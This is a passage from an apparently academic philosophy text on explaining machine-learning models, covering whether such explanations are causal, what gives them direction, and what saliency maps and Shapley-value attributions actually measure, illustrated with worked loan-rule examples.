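Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, gives two arguments for the objection. The first starts from how computer scientists define machine learning. They take a set of examples, each an input paired with a correct output, and use an optimisation procedure to find a function that reproduces the pairs with as little error as possible. On this view, people want an explanation of how that function behaves, not of the electrical activity in the chip that calculates it.

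The second argument is about software in general. A bank can replace every machine that runs Rule A without changing the rule, so the rule is not identical to any physical object. A machine can also run the rule wrongly, which makes sense only if the program sets a standard that the machine can fail to meet. Several philosophers conclude that software is an abstract artefact, meaning that people make it for a purpose, as they do a chair, but it is not a physical thing. Buijsman agrees, and infers that strictly speaking there are no causes in a machine-learning system, even though each step of a running program causes the next.

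Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher hold that feeding an image into their mammogram classifier and passing it through the network's layers are causal processes, and that the signals between nodes are causal interactions. Buijsman accepts that these processes and interactions happen in the computer, but denies that an explanation of the model should be about them.

Who is right depends on what is being explained. Rule A's approval of high incomes is a fact about a function and holds at no particular time, whereas the bank's refusal of an applicant on Tuesday is an event. Suppose a memory fault turned her high income into a low one before the program applied the rule. The function gives "approve" for the form she submitted, so it can't explain why the bank refused her, but the fault can. Buijsman treats the possibility of malfunctions as a reason to distinguish the abstract system from the machine,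 and adds that the two give the same answers when nothing malfunctions. But an applicant who asks why the bank refused her is asking about the event, which has causes even when the machine works properly.

Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, distinguishes a function from the model that computes it and treats the function as one property of the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call neural networks mathematical objects but still look for causal-mechanistic explanations of them, partly because researchers can intervene on a network at any point, as precisely as they like. The two views are compatible if researchers intervene on a running copy of the network.

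### Dependence without causes

Buijsman still thinks that explanations of models show what the models' outputs depend on. A different input could have produced a different output, and different training data could have produced a different function. Facial recognition systems, for instance, used to be far less accurate for people with darker skin. Researchers traced the gap to training data that consisted mainly of light-skinned faces, and more representative data reduced it significantly. Buijsman thinks such explanations work as Woodward described, by showing how the thing being explained would have been different, and that they don't need the word "cause".

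Counterfactuals are hard to interpret in mathematics, because 2 + 2 could not have been 5. On Lewis's theory, any counterfactual that starts from an impossibility is automatically true, so it cannot explain anything. Baron, Colyvan and Ripley try to avoid this problem in *A Counterfactual Approach to Explanation in Mathematics* (2020). Their definition, as Buijsman presents it, compares worlds by their closeness to ours, as Lewis's does, but includes impossible worlds. Their earlier paper, *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference* (2017), uses structural equations to model how impossible changes to mathematics would affect physical facts.

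This approach is controversial. *Counter Countermathematical Explanations* (Kasirzadeh, 2021) argues that explanations built on such counterfactuals do not simply parallel ordinary counterfactual explanations. *Challenges Facing Counterfactual Accounts of Explanation in Mathematics* (Lange, 2021) grants that the counterfactuals can be informative, but objects that they make it too easy for something to count as an explanation.

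Most explanations of a model's output can avoid this dispute. To evaluate "If her income had been high, Rule A would have approved her", we imagine a different form, which is possible, and apply the actual rule to it. We need impossible worlds only if we suppose that the same function had a different value for the same input. Even supposing a different weight doesn't require this, because we can say that the bank would have been using a different function.

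Buijsman then checks how much of Woodward's definition of an intervention on *X* with respect to *Y* survives without the word "cause".

| Woodward's condition | What remains in a model |
|---|---|
| The intervention causes *X* | We consider a case where *X* (an input, the training data or an internal value) is different |
| It alone determines *X* | *X* no longer depends on whatever used to set it |
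| It affects *Y* only through *X* | A changed input affects the output only through the function, and changed data affect the function only through training |
| It is independent of *Y*'s other causes | Nothing else in the model changes along with *X* |

Each condition survives in part, but the first loses the most, because we only suppose that an input is different instead of making it different. This removes the direction built into Woodward's interventions. If a function has an inverse, we can also suppose a different output and calculate the input, and the weakened conditions seem to hold just as well.

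### Equations that run both ways

We have already deduced an applicant's income from her credit score, and Wachter and colleagues' method searches for an input that gives a desired output. Buijsman adds that one can often work out what data a model learned from. He expects that someone who knew exactly the starting weights, the training procedure and the result could recover the data. The attacks he cites mostly do something easier. They detect whether a particular record was in the training data. Still, nobody would explain a hospital's patient records by citing a model trained on them.

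Jansson and Saatsi (2016), in *Explanatory Abstractions*, propose that the direction of explanation comes from one-way determinacy. For example, a mother with 23 strawberries can't divide them equally among her three children without cutting any. The number of strawberries determines that she will fail, but her failure doesn't determine the number, because she would also fail with 22 or 25. So the number explains the failure and not the reverse. If she had succeeded, she would have had a different number of strawberries, but Jansson and Saatsi don't count this as an explanation of the number, because her failure leaves the actual number open.

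This works for the mammogram classifier, because many images fall into the same category, but not for Rule B's refusals. Rule B refuses an applicant exactly when her income and savings are both low, so the refusal and the two low values guarantee each other. If we cite only her low income, the test even gives the wrong direction. The refusal guarantees that her income was low, but her low income did not guarantee the refusal, since she would have been approved if her savings had been high.

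*Facing asymmetry* (Jäntgen 2021) shows that one-way determinacy gives the right direction of explanation for a mathematical relation when the actual explanans allows only one outcome and other values of the explanans could have given the same outcome. When the relation is one-to-one, Jäntgen suggests accepting that the explanation runs both ways. If Rule B's decisions are mathematical facts, a refusal would then explain the applicant's low income and savings, which is hard to believe.

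One of Jansson and Saatsi's examples has the same problem. In the eighteenth century, nobody could make a round tour of Königsberg that crossed each of its seven bridges exactly once. Jansson and Saatsi count 395 ways to connect four land masses with at most two bridges between any pair. A tour is possible in exactly those systems that are even, meaning that every land mass has an even number of bridges. They say that whether a tour is possible depends on whether the system is even, and not the reverse. But among these 395 systems, each fact determines the other. They add that evenness depends only on the number of bridges, which is plausible, but one-way determinacy does not establish it.

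In *Asymmetries as a Challenge to Counterfactual Accounts of Non-Causal Explanation*, Lange (2019) argues that several accounts of this kind, including Jansson and Saatsi's, fail to explain asymmetry. Buijsman discusses two of Lange's cases. In one, someone throws a rock and breaks a window. Without the throw, the window would not have broken. But it also seems true that if the window had not broken, nobody would have thrown the rock, since removing the throw changes the world less than making the glass bulletproof.

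The other case describes the mother's result more fully. Each of the three children has seven strawberries, and two are left over. This result does settle the number of strawberries, since 3 × 7 + 2 = 23. One-way determinacy held only because we had described the result vaguely, as a failure.

Jäntgen replies that Lange's counterexamples either change values that the test holds fixed or involve relations that are not many-to-one. This defends the test within its limits, but when we describe the result in full, the number of strawberries still explains the result and not the reverse. The window case is less convincing. On Lewis's ranking of worlds, as Jäntgen explains it, the closest world is one where a small miracle saves the glass at the last moment, after the throw, because that world matches ours for longest, so the backward counterfactual is false.

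However, Lewis's ranking depends on when things happen, and Jäntgen argues that it is unclear how to apply it to timeless facts. The ranking can therefore give a direction of dependence for the bank's refusal on Tuesday, but probably not for the value of a function.

Buijsman thinks that software for finding counterfactual explanations also undermines one-way determinacy, because once we choose a distance measure, it returns a single nearest input for any output we want. But the software needs the actual input to find the nearest alternative. Jansson and Saatsi's test is about whether the output determines the actual input, and a mammogram's category still does not determine which image the hospital submitted.

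Other philosophers look for the direction of explanation outside the mathematics. Gijsbers (2017), in *A Quasi-interventionist Theory of Mathematical Explanation*, concludes that the asymmetry of mathematical explanations is subjective. Wayne (2021), in *Explanatory asymmetry in non-causal explanation*, appeals to the theoretical context in which someone offers an explanation. Whatever their merits for mathematics and physics, neither view seems right for the bank's credit score, which depends on income no matter who is asking.

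### The order of execution

Any machine that runs a program has to carry out some of its instructions before others. Buijsman proposes that this order gives explanations of models their direction. The training data must exist before training starts, and the program must read an application before it can return a decision. If someone overwrites the decision while the program is running, the application stays the same.

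Order in time can't be enough by itself, because a program could print an applicant's tax band before applying Rule A without using the band to decide. Two steps that don't use each other's results can also run in either order, or at the same time on different chips. Buijsman's formulation is better. He says that we determine one value using another, which means the direction comes from which earlier values each step uses.

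The proposal also brings causation back, because Buijsman says we can rely on the asymmetry of causation in the machines that run a program, even though he has argued that explanations of a model should not be about those machines. The two claims are consistent, because an abstract artefact may get some of its features from the physical things it is meant to control. But bringing causation back leaves much less disagreement between him and Erasmus and colleagues.

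It also fits only one of his two arguments. Mathematicians usually define a function as a set of input-output pairs, which has no steps. So execution order can give a model's explanations a direction if the model is a program, but not if it is just a function.

In an invertible network, each output comes from exactly one input, and the same weights can be used to calculate the input from the output. Some image generators are invertible networks that turn random noise into a picture and can also recover the noise from the picture. One layer of such a network might take (income, savings) and return (income, savings + 2 × income). It turns (4, 3) into (4, 11), and its inverse subtracts 2 × 4 from 11 to recover the 3.

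One-way determinacy gives no direction here, because the noise and the picture each determine the other. Execution order does give a direction to each run. When the network generates a picture from noise, changing the noise changes the picture, but painting over the finished picture doesn't change the noise. When it recovers noise from a photograph, changing a pixel changes the noise, but overwriting the noise doesn't change the photograph. These answers seem right, and they differ even though the weights are the same, so the direction belongs to the program or the particular run. We therefore need to know which way the network ran before we can say whether the noise explains the picture.

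We can also write Rule B as a lookup table with eight rows, one for each combination of its three two-valued features. Six rows contain "approve" and two contain "refuse". On paper, the table has no direction, since a clerk can look up the decision for a form or the two kinds of form that lead to "refuse". When a program finds the row for a form and returns the decision, the execution order correctly implies that the decision depends on the form and not the reverse.

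But the program uses all three fields, including education, to find the row. Changing the education field sends it to a different row with the same decision. Execution order therefore shows which way dependence can run, but we still have to change a value to find out whether the decision depends on it.

The table and the original program also respond differently to internal changes. Deleting the savings condition from Rule B's code changes two of the eight decisions, while editing one entry in the table changes only one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly hold that an explanation can match all of a network's outputs without being faithful to the network, because the network may use a different algorithm.

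### Explanations by constraint

Some facts about models have explanations that don't mention any particular run. Buijsman discusses a theorem about fairness by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan. In one of their examples, a test estimates each person's risk of carrying a disease that is more common in women than in men. They proved that, unless the test predicts perfectly, it must have at least one of three defects:

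- Its estimates are systematically too high or too low for at least one gender.
- Healthy people of one gender get higher estimates on average than healthy people of the other.
- Carriers of one gender get higher estimates on average than carriers of the other.

A short calculation shows why. Suppose 20% of women and 10% of men are carriers, and the test has none of these defects. Carriers then get the same average estimate, *c*, whatever their gender, and healthy people get the same average estimate, *h*. Since the estimates are not skewed, they must average 0.2 for women and 0.1 for men:

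0.2*c* + 0.8*h* = 0.2

0.1*c* + 0.9*h* = 0.1

The only solution is *c* = 1 and *h* = 0, so the test would have to be certain about everyone and always right.

This explains why developers who remove one kind of unfairness from an imperfect test still find another. Philosophers call it an explanation by constraint, because it shows that the result had to hold whatever the causes were. According to Jansson and Saatsi, Lange thinks such explanations work by showing that the fact being explained was more inevitable than causes could make it.

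Jansson and Saatsi think these explanations, too, work by showing dependence. The mother would have succeeded with 21 or 24 strawberries. Someone who knew that 23 had to fail, but not which numbers would have worked, might have no explanation.

The fairness example fits their view, because the conflict depends on men and women having different carrier rates. If 15% of each were carriers, the two equations would be identical, and an imperfect test with *c* = 0.66 and *h* = 0.06 could avoid all three defects. Buijsman instead asks what would have happened without the constraint, which requires us to suppose that a theorem is false. A case in which the disease is equally common in both groups is easier to understand and could actually happen.

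These explanations need a direction, but execution order can't provide it because a theorem is not a step in a program. Povich's *A conventionalist account of distinctively mathematical explanation* discusses Terry, who can't untie his knot because it is a trefoil knot, which is mathematically distinct from an unknotted loop. If Terry did untie his knot, the same mathematics would imply that it was not a trefoil, but his untying it would not explain why it wasn't. We can reverse the fairness explanation in the same way. If an imperfect test has none of the three defects, the disease must be equally common in men and women, but the test doesn't explain how common the disease is.

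Interventions can supply the direction of explanation in this case. Making the disease more common among men would change which tests are possible, but redesigning the test would not change who carries the disease. This works because the disease's prevalence can change, but it would not help explain why the theorem itself is true.

Buijsman concludes that non-causal explanations get their direction from more than one source. He considers whether grounding alone could provide it in every case. One fact grounds another if the second holds in virtue of the first. On one account of mathematical explanation, simpler concepts ground more complex ones. But a model may use complex inputs to predict something simple, and we would still explain the prediction by citing the inputs.

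A single explanation may also need both a constraint and an order of events. Buijsman's other example of explanation by constraint is a theory of why very large networks don't just memorise their training data. On this theory, any method of prediction has to trade off compressing its inputs against predicting accurately, and networks do this well because they first store more and more information about the inputs and then discard what isn't needed for prediction. Execution order can give a direction to the part of the explanation about discarding, which happens during training, but not to the part about the trade-off, which isn't an event.

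## What saliency maps and attribution scores measure

The most popular explanations of model outputs are feature attributions, not guarantees or counterfactuals. An attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners who had worked with explanation methods. Twenty-four had used feature attribution, and 15 said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation. Checking a score requires knowing what it measures, and the best-known methods measure different things.

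### Four ways to score a feature

The simplest score is the gradient of the output with respect to each feature, ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ. We can compute it from only the model and one input. For an image, it gives a number for every pixel, which researchers display as a saliency map. The gradient measures how fast the output would change if we changed one feature very slightly and left the others alone.

Sometimes a slight change is too small to matter. Consider

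*f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*),

where ReLU(*z*) is *z* if *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. The output rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the gradient is 0, although the output would fall to 0 if *x* were 0. Researchers call this saturation.

Integrated gradients avoids the problem by comparing the input with a baseline **x′**, such as a black image. It adds up the gradients along the straight line between the two:

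IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x′*ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ(**x′** + α(**x** − **x′**)) dα

In our example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The integral is therefore ½ and the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which is the amount the output would fall if we replaced *x* with the baseline.

With several features, the score no longer measures the effect of changing one feature alone, because they all move along the line together. For example, if *f* = *x*₁*x*₂, both features equal 1 and both baselines are 0, then each feature gets a score of ½. But setting either feature to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

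LIME samples inputs **z** around the actual one, runs the model on them and looks for the simple linear model *g* that minimises

Σ π(**z**)(*f*(**z**) − *g*(**z**))² + Ω(*g*)

The weight π(**z**) is larger for samples closer to the actual input, and Ω penalises complicated choices of *g*. The scores are the coefficients of *g*, and each estimates how much the output would change, on average in this neighbourhood, per unit change in the feature. The scores depend on the size of the neighbourhood. For our saturated function at *x* = 2, the score is 0 if all the samples lie between 1 and 3, and about 0.16 if they are spread evenly from 0 to 4 with equal weights.

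SHAP uses the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides the proceeds of cooperation among the players. It needs a value function *v*(*S*), the rule for what the output counts as when we know only the features in the set *S*. A common choice is the average output when those features have their actual values and the others vary. The score of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

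where *d* is the number of features and the sum covers every set *S* that doesn't contain *i*. This is the feature's average marginal contribution over all the orders in which we could reveal the features.

Suppose half of all applicants have high income and half have high savings, independently of each other. Rule B then approves three quarters of them. For an applicant who has both, revealing her income first raises the approval rate from 0.75 to 1, and revealing it second adds nothing. Her income therefore gets a score of (0.25 + 0) / 2 = 0.125. Her savings also get 0.125, and her education gets 0. Each score averages the answers to several what-if questions, most of which concern applicants whose other details differ from hers.

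### Dividing a total

Supporters of integrated gradients and SHAP often defend them by their axioms:

- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a reference output.
- **Linearity:** if one model's output is the sum of two others' outputs, its scores are the sums of their scores.
- **Symmetry:** two features that contribute equally to every set of other features get the same score.
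- **Null feature:** a feature that never contributes anything gets 0.

For any given value function, Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy all four. Integrated gradients satisfies versions of them too.

Only the last axiom directly concerns dependence. It gives a score of 0 to any feature that never makes a difference, but a feature with a score of 0 may still make a difference. The other axioms are sensible rules for business partners dividing a profit, where the shares must add up to the total, but the effects of features don't have to add up in this way.

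A rule stricter than Rule B approves only applicants who have both high income and high savings. Our applicant has both, and the reference applicant has neither.

| | Rule B | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| She loses the loan if only her income falls | no | yes |
| She loses the loan if only her savings fall | no | yes |
| Score for income | ½ | ½ |
| Score for savings | ½ | ½ |

Any method that satisfies the axioms must give these scores. Completeness makes them add up to 1, symmetry gives income and savings equal scores, and education gets zero. The scores divide the credit correctly under both rules, but she can't learn from them whether she would keep the loan if her savings fell.

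The scores trivially satisfy the entailment thesis. By completeness, the reference output plus all the scores equals the actual output, so together they entail it. But we had to run the model to get the scores, and a different division of the same total would entail the output equally well. This is no better than deducing a claim from a statement that already includes it.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, accept that attribution methods conflict. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They consider it usually "ill-posed" to ask which method is correct, because that amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. That seems right for dividing a total among features. But whether the applicant would keep her loan if her savings were different has a correct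 answer, which anyone can find by editing the savings field and running the model again.

### Guessing how a model behaves

Suppose three functions of one feature all output 0 at *x* = 0 and 1 at *x* = 2. The first is our saturated function, the second is *x*/2, and the third rises to 2 at *x* = 1 before falling back to 1. With a baseline of 0, any complete method must give *x* a score of 1 at *x* = 2 in all three cases. But raising *x* slightly from 2 leaves the first output unchanged, raises the second and lowers the third.

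In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau and colleagues consider someone who sees only the attribution scores and must choose between two hypotheses about the model, such as that raising a feature would raise the output or that it wouldn't. They prove that if the attribution method is complete and linear, as integrated gradients and SHAP are, no way of interpreting the scores is guaranteed to beat random guessing. The result requires only that the model could be any member of a moderately rich class, a condition neural networks easily meet.

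We can see roughly why in models that add up a separate function of each feature. Each feature's score then depends only on how much its own function changes between the reference and the actual input. We can bend that function near the actual input, as in the three examples, without changing the score.

This result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that the scores are uninformative about the models people actually train. It also doesn't apply to plain gradients, which aren't complete and which by definition measure the effect of slight changes. The theorem limits what we can infer from a single method, although Sarpong and Commey cite it as evidence that different methods are bound to disagree. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then testing the model directly on suitable inputs.

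*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns rankings of collinear features, where one feature largely determines another. If education and income nearly always match, two equally accurate loan models might rely on different ones. A ranking that orders every pair of features and is the same for both models must then be wrong about one of them. This makes it hard to establish which features matter for loans in general, but it doesn't prevent a correct ranking for the one model a bank uses.

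### Associations or effects

Sarpong and Commey state that most attribution methods, including all gradient-based ones, compute "associational quantities". They think the scores become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose. But they also describe one standard way of computing SHAP, which replaces the unknown features with reference values, as "a hard intervention".

These statements are compatible if they concern different outcomes. The bank's credit score is 3 × income + 2 × savings, so its gradient for savings is 2. This is the effect on the score of adding one unit to the savings field. It can't be an association among applicants, because we can read it off the formula without any data about them. The gradient doesn't measure how saving more affects whether someone repays a loan, which we can't learn from the formula.

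*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) discusses suppressors, a kind of feature that separates the two outcomes completely. A suppressor is unrelated to the outcome being predicted but helps a model remove noise from another feature. Suppose repayment depends on an applicant's own savings, but the form records only her total deposits and how much of that money a relative has lent her. The model subtracts the relative's loan from the deposits. If relatives lend without regard to how much people have saved, the size of that loan is statistically unrelated to repayment, but the model can't work out her savings without it.

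The gradient for the relative's loan is −1. Clark and colleagues cite a proposal by Wilming and colleagues that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. The score is wrong by that standard, but it is correct as a claim about the model, because adding one unit to the field lowers the output by one. Specifying whether we mean the model's output or the outcome in the world therefore resolves much of the dispute.

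One version of SHAP conditions on the known features instead of setting the others independently, so its scores can reflect associations between features even when we interpret them as claims about the model.

Khademi and Honavar (2020), in *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models*, object that attribution methods mostly measure how inputs correlate with outputs. They treat each input feature like a medical treatment and estimate its average causal effect on the model's output. They do this by weighting a set of recorded inputs so that the feature is no longer correlated with the others. But they also assume that we can run the model on any input, in which case we can vary one feature directly. We would need the weights only if we were limited to past records.

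### Tests of saliency maps

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on the model at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working backwards, and separately trained networks on shuffled labels. A map that reflects what a network has learned should change in both cases. Plain gradient maps did change. However, maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back through the network, barely changed when the later layers became random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector.

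Later work weakened these conclusions. Yona and Greenfeld argued in 2021 that some of the results came from the choice of image tasks rather than the methods. Binder and colleagues showed in 2023 that features with strong signals in the early layers tend to keep their influence when the later layers are randomized, so even a faithful map should change only partly. They also found that uninformative maps can easily do well on the test.

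Clark and colleagues ran a more direct experiment with 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They put a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in one version of the data, on half of each in a second version, and on none in a third. They trained 25 networks on each version. Those trained on the first version did learn to use the watermark. They scored 0.92 on test images with the same pattern, but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. (On this measure, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

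They then applied five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and a gradient-based version of SHAP, and divided the average importance inside the watermarked area by the average over the whole image. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in this ratio, while the watermark's usefulness as a clue in training explained at most 3%. An edge filter that doesn't use the network produced similar maps.

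The watermark also got much less importance when the researchers encoded bright pixels as small numbers instead of large ones. For integrated gradients with a baseline of 0, this is probably because the formula multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline.

So if a map highlights a watermark, we can't conclude that the network learned to use it as a clue. But watermarks evidently changed some outputs even in networks that had never seen one in training. Those networks scored 0.90 on clean test images, 0.87 when half the images had a watermark, and 0.85 when most of the dogs and few of the cats did. A map that highlights a watermark may therefore be right about what the output depended on, even though it is poor evidence about what the network learned. Clark and colleagues also discarded the signs of the attribution scores, and the signed scores might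 have differed more between the three groups.

### High scores for irrelevant features

When Rule B approves an applicant with high income and low savings, her savings appear in no abductive explanation. But the Shapley values, calculated as before, are 0.375 for her income and −0.125 for her savings.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, show that such a feature can even get the largest score. Their example has four yes-or-no features. We can read it as a bank that reviews an application by hand only if it arrived online and exactly one of three documents is missing. The bank therefore doesn't review an online application with all three documents by hand. The documents guarantee this however the application arrived, so they form the only abductive explanation. If all combinations of features are equally likely, each document gets a Shapley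 value of −0.12 and applying online gets 0.17. They also prove that such functions exist for any number of features from four upwards.

The 0.17 is calculated correctly. The bank would review 3/16 of all possible applications and 3/8 of the online ones, so applying online makes a review more likely on average. Applying online therefore can't explain why the bank did not review this application. A defender of SHAP could say that the positive sign already conveys this, since it shows that applying online counted towards a review.

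In an example from Létoffé and colleagues, the sign of the score doesn't help. Suppose a model gives a credit rating of 1 to everyone with a guarantor. Without a guarantor, people with high savings get 1.5 and people with low savings get −0.5. An applicant with a guarantor and high savings gets 1. Removing the guarantor would change her rating to 1.5, while changing only her savings would leave it at 1. Yet the guarantor gets a Shapley value of 0 and her savings get 0.25.

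The guarantor's attribution score is 0 because two contributions cancel. If we reveal the guarantor first, the expected rating rises from 0.75 to 1. If we reveal her savings first, it rises to 1.25, and revealing the guarantor then lowers it to 1. Having a guarantor ensures the rating and also makes a difference to it, so the entailment thesis and the dependence thesis both support citing the guarantor, but neither supports citing her savings.

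These are exact Shapley values. Software that estimates them adds its own errors. Huang and Marques-Silva report in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) that SHAP's ranking of the features almost never matched the ranking from exact values.

Létoffé and colleagues call attribution scores misleading if they disagree with abductive explanations about which features are irrelevant. A supporter of SHAP could reject that definition and object that Shapley values and abductive explanations measure different things. Huang and Marques-Silva address this objection in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), pointing out that a feature in no abductive explanation is in no contrastive one either, so nobody needs to change it to alter the output. This is a good reply for someone who wants to know about her own application, but it doesn't count against using SHAP to describe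 how a feature shifts the output across many applicants.

A second objection is that the counterexamples are artificial. The critics who found them have since found others among classifiers with more than two classes and among continuous models. These examples don't show how often the worst cases occur in practice, but Rule B shows that an irrelevant feature can get a score even in an ordinary model.

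*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) traces the problem to the value function and keeps Shapley's formula. *The Explanation Game -- Rekindled* (2025) adopts a replacement value function in which *v*(*S*) is 1 if the features in *S* guarantee the output and 0 if they don't.

| Case | Usual Shapley values | Values after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Rule B, income and savings high | income 0.125, savings 0.125 | income ½, savings ½ |
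| Rule B, income high, savings low | income 0.375, savings −0.125 | income 1, savings 0 |
| Online application with three documents | each document −0.12, online 0.17 | each document ⅓, online 0 |
| Guarantor and high savings | guarantor 0, savings 0.25 | guarantor 1, savings 0 |

The repaired scores are 0 for exactly those features that appear in no abductive explanation. But they can't be negative, so they no longer show whether a feature raised or lowered the output. They summarise the abductive explanations, so they are only as informative about dependence as those explanations are. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) takes a related approach to database queries, scoring each record by counting the minimal sets of records that produce the answer.

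Létoffé and colleagues compared SHAP with nuSHAP, a program that estimates the repaired scores, on 11 datasets. They measured how similar the two programs' rankings of the top five features were, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for the same ranking. The average ranged from 0.84 on a small dataset of flowers to 0 on images of handwritten digits. They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation", which is true of the digits but not of the flowers. For complex models, nuSHAP checks each guarantee only against a sample of inputs. Like other explanations based on samples, it could therefore assign importance to a feature that the model never uses.

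### Features that are not there

In a structural causal model, an absence can be a cause because it is one of the values a variable can take. A loan form has a field for savings, so an attribution method can assign a score to low savings. But a saliency map can highlight only the pixels in a photograph, and no pixel in a photograph of an Irish setter represents the absence of a spaniel's snout.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, trained a small network to tell whether an image contained a green pixel. The network's output for "no green pixel" had a positive connection to red and blue pixels and a negative connection to green ones. On an image without green, integrated gradients highlighted the red and blue pixels, although these were equally common in both classes. With a black baseline, integrated gradients always gives a black pixel a score of 0 because it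 doesn't differ from the baseline, even if turning it green would reverse the decision.

One proposal is to also score the "no green pixel" output on images that do contain green. The green pixel then gets a negative score, showing that its presence lowers that output. This method explains one image partly by examining others.

The same thing happens in larger networks. For each unit in the last layer before the classifier, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a corner. In VGG19, a standard image network, random patches reduced the average activation from 2.98 to 2.68, while patches chosen for activating the unit least reduced it to 0.94. In ResNet-50, the average fell from 0.18 to 0.16 with random patches and to 0.03 with the chosen ones. Because the researchers added the patches themselves, and random patches had little effect, this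 is good evidence that the activations depended on the absence of particular patterns.

Overlooking absences matters when developers use attributions to correct a model. Hesse and colleagues trained networks on images of skin lesions in which every benign lesion had a coloured patch beside it and no malignant one did. On images without patches, an uncorrected network was right 51% of the time. Accuracy rose to 77% when training penalised attributing the "benign" output to the patch, and to 81% when it also penalised attributing the "malignant" output to the patch. A network trained without the bias also reached 81%.

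Hesse and colleagues conclude that this removed the bias. But when they added patches to the malignant images, the corrected network's accuracy on those images fell from 88% to 43%. The patches received only 8% of the attribution in this test, yet the network's output still depended heavily on them.

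## Criteria that would make attributions asymmetric

Suppose that education and income are closely correlated among a bank's applicants. Education might influence income, income might influence education by paying for courses, or family wealth might influence both. The most common kinds of Shapley value give the same scores in all three cases, so they can't distinguish causes from effects among the features. Several groups of researchers have tried to build the direction of causation into attribution scores, but they disagree about whether it should come from the model alone or also from causal relations in the world.

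### Three kinds of symmetry

Symmetry in attributions can concern the direction from input to output, the direction among the inputs, or a rule for sharing credit equally.

Which variable we call the input and which the output is just a matter of labelling. Suppose a bank uses credit scores to determine interest rates. We could still label the rate as the input and the score as the output, using the formula score = 3 × (10 − rate). Suppose the average applicant has a rate of 6% and a score of 12, and another applicant has a rate of 4% and a score of 18. Any method whose attributions must add up to the difference from the average score gives the second applicant's rate an attribution of 6, even though overwriting her rate would not change her score.

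The direction among the inputs is the direction of dependence between education and income. Both are fields on the same form, and the Shapley formula does not specify which comes first.

The symmetry axiom requires equal scores for equal contributions, without reference to causes. Features that the model treats alike can still get different scores. Suppose a bank adds up an applicant's ratings for income and savings, each 1 or 2. If 90% of applicants have a 2 for income and 20% have a 2 for savings, the averages are 1.9 and 1.2. An applicant rated 2 on both gets scores of 0.1 for income and 0.8 for savings. Sundararajan and Najmi regarded a case like this as a violation of symmetry. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, reply that the value further from its average contributes more to the total being unusual. This seems right, since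 the scores are supposed to explain why her total is 0.9 above average.

### Three value functions

Shapley values depend on the choice of value function *v*(*S*), where *S* is the set of known features. There are three main candidates:

- **Conditional:** *v*(*S*) = E[*f*(**X**) | **X**_S = **x**_S], the average output among people who share the known values.
- **Marginal:** *v*(*S*) = E[*f*(**x**_S, **X**_rest)], the average output when we keep the known values and copy the remaining ones from people drawn at random from the whole population.
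- **Causal:** *v*(*S*) = E[*f*(**X**) | do(**X**_S = **x**_S)], the average output if we intervened in the world to give people the known values.

As before, half of applicants have high education, and income matches education 90% of the time. Rule A uses only income, so it approves half of all applicants, and its average output is 0.5. For an applicant with high education and high income, the output is 1, which is 0.5 above the average. The attributions divide this difference between education and income.

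All three value functions set *v* to 0.5 when we know nothing about her and to 1 when we know her income, whether or not we also know her education. They differ only in the value of *v* when we know her education alone. Education adds *v*(education) − 0.5 if we reveal it first and nothing if we reveal it second, so its score is the average, (*v*(education) − 0.5)/2, and income gets the rest.

Among people with high education, 90% have high incomes, so the conditional value is 0.9, which gives education an attribution of 0.2 and income 0.3. To compute the marginal value, we set education to "high" and take the income of a random applicant. The result is 0.5, so education gets an attribution of 0 and income gets 0.5.

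The causal value depends on which feature causes the other. If education causes income, giving people high education raises the share with high incomes to 0.9, and education scores 0.2 and income 0.3. If income causes education, giving people high education does not change their incomes, and education scores 0 and income 0.5.

The conditional scores are the same under both causal directions because they depend only on how often values occur together, which is the same in both cases. This is the flagpole problem again, since the frequencies, like the equation in that problem, don't specify the direction of causation.

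### The model's causes or the world's

Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP, defined it with the conditional value function but approximated it with the marginal one because that is easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal function is the right definition and that other researchers' attempts to improve on the approximation made it worse.

In one example, two yes-or-no features always match and the model uses only one of them. When both are 1, conditional Shapley values give each feature 0.25. The unused feature gets a nonzero score because knowing it changes the conditional average. This doesn't violate the axiom that a feature that never contributes gets 0, because the axiom applies to the value function. The axiom therefore doesn't guarantee a score of 0 for a feature that the model ignores.

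Their positive argument distinguishes an applicant's true features from the values entered on the form. The form's values cause the output. If a clerk overwrites one field, the other fields keep their values, however strongly the true features influence one another. It follows that

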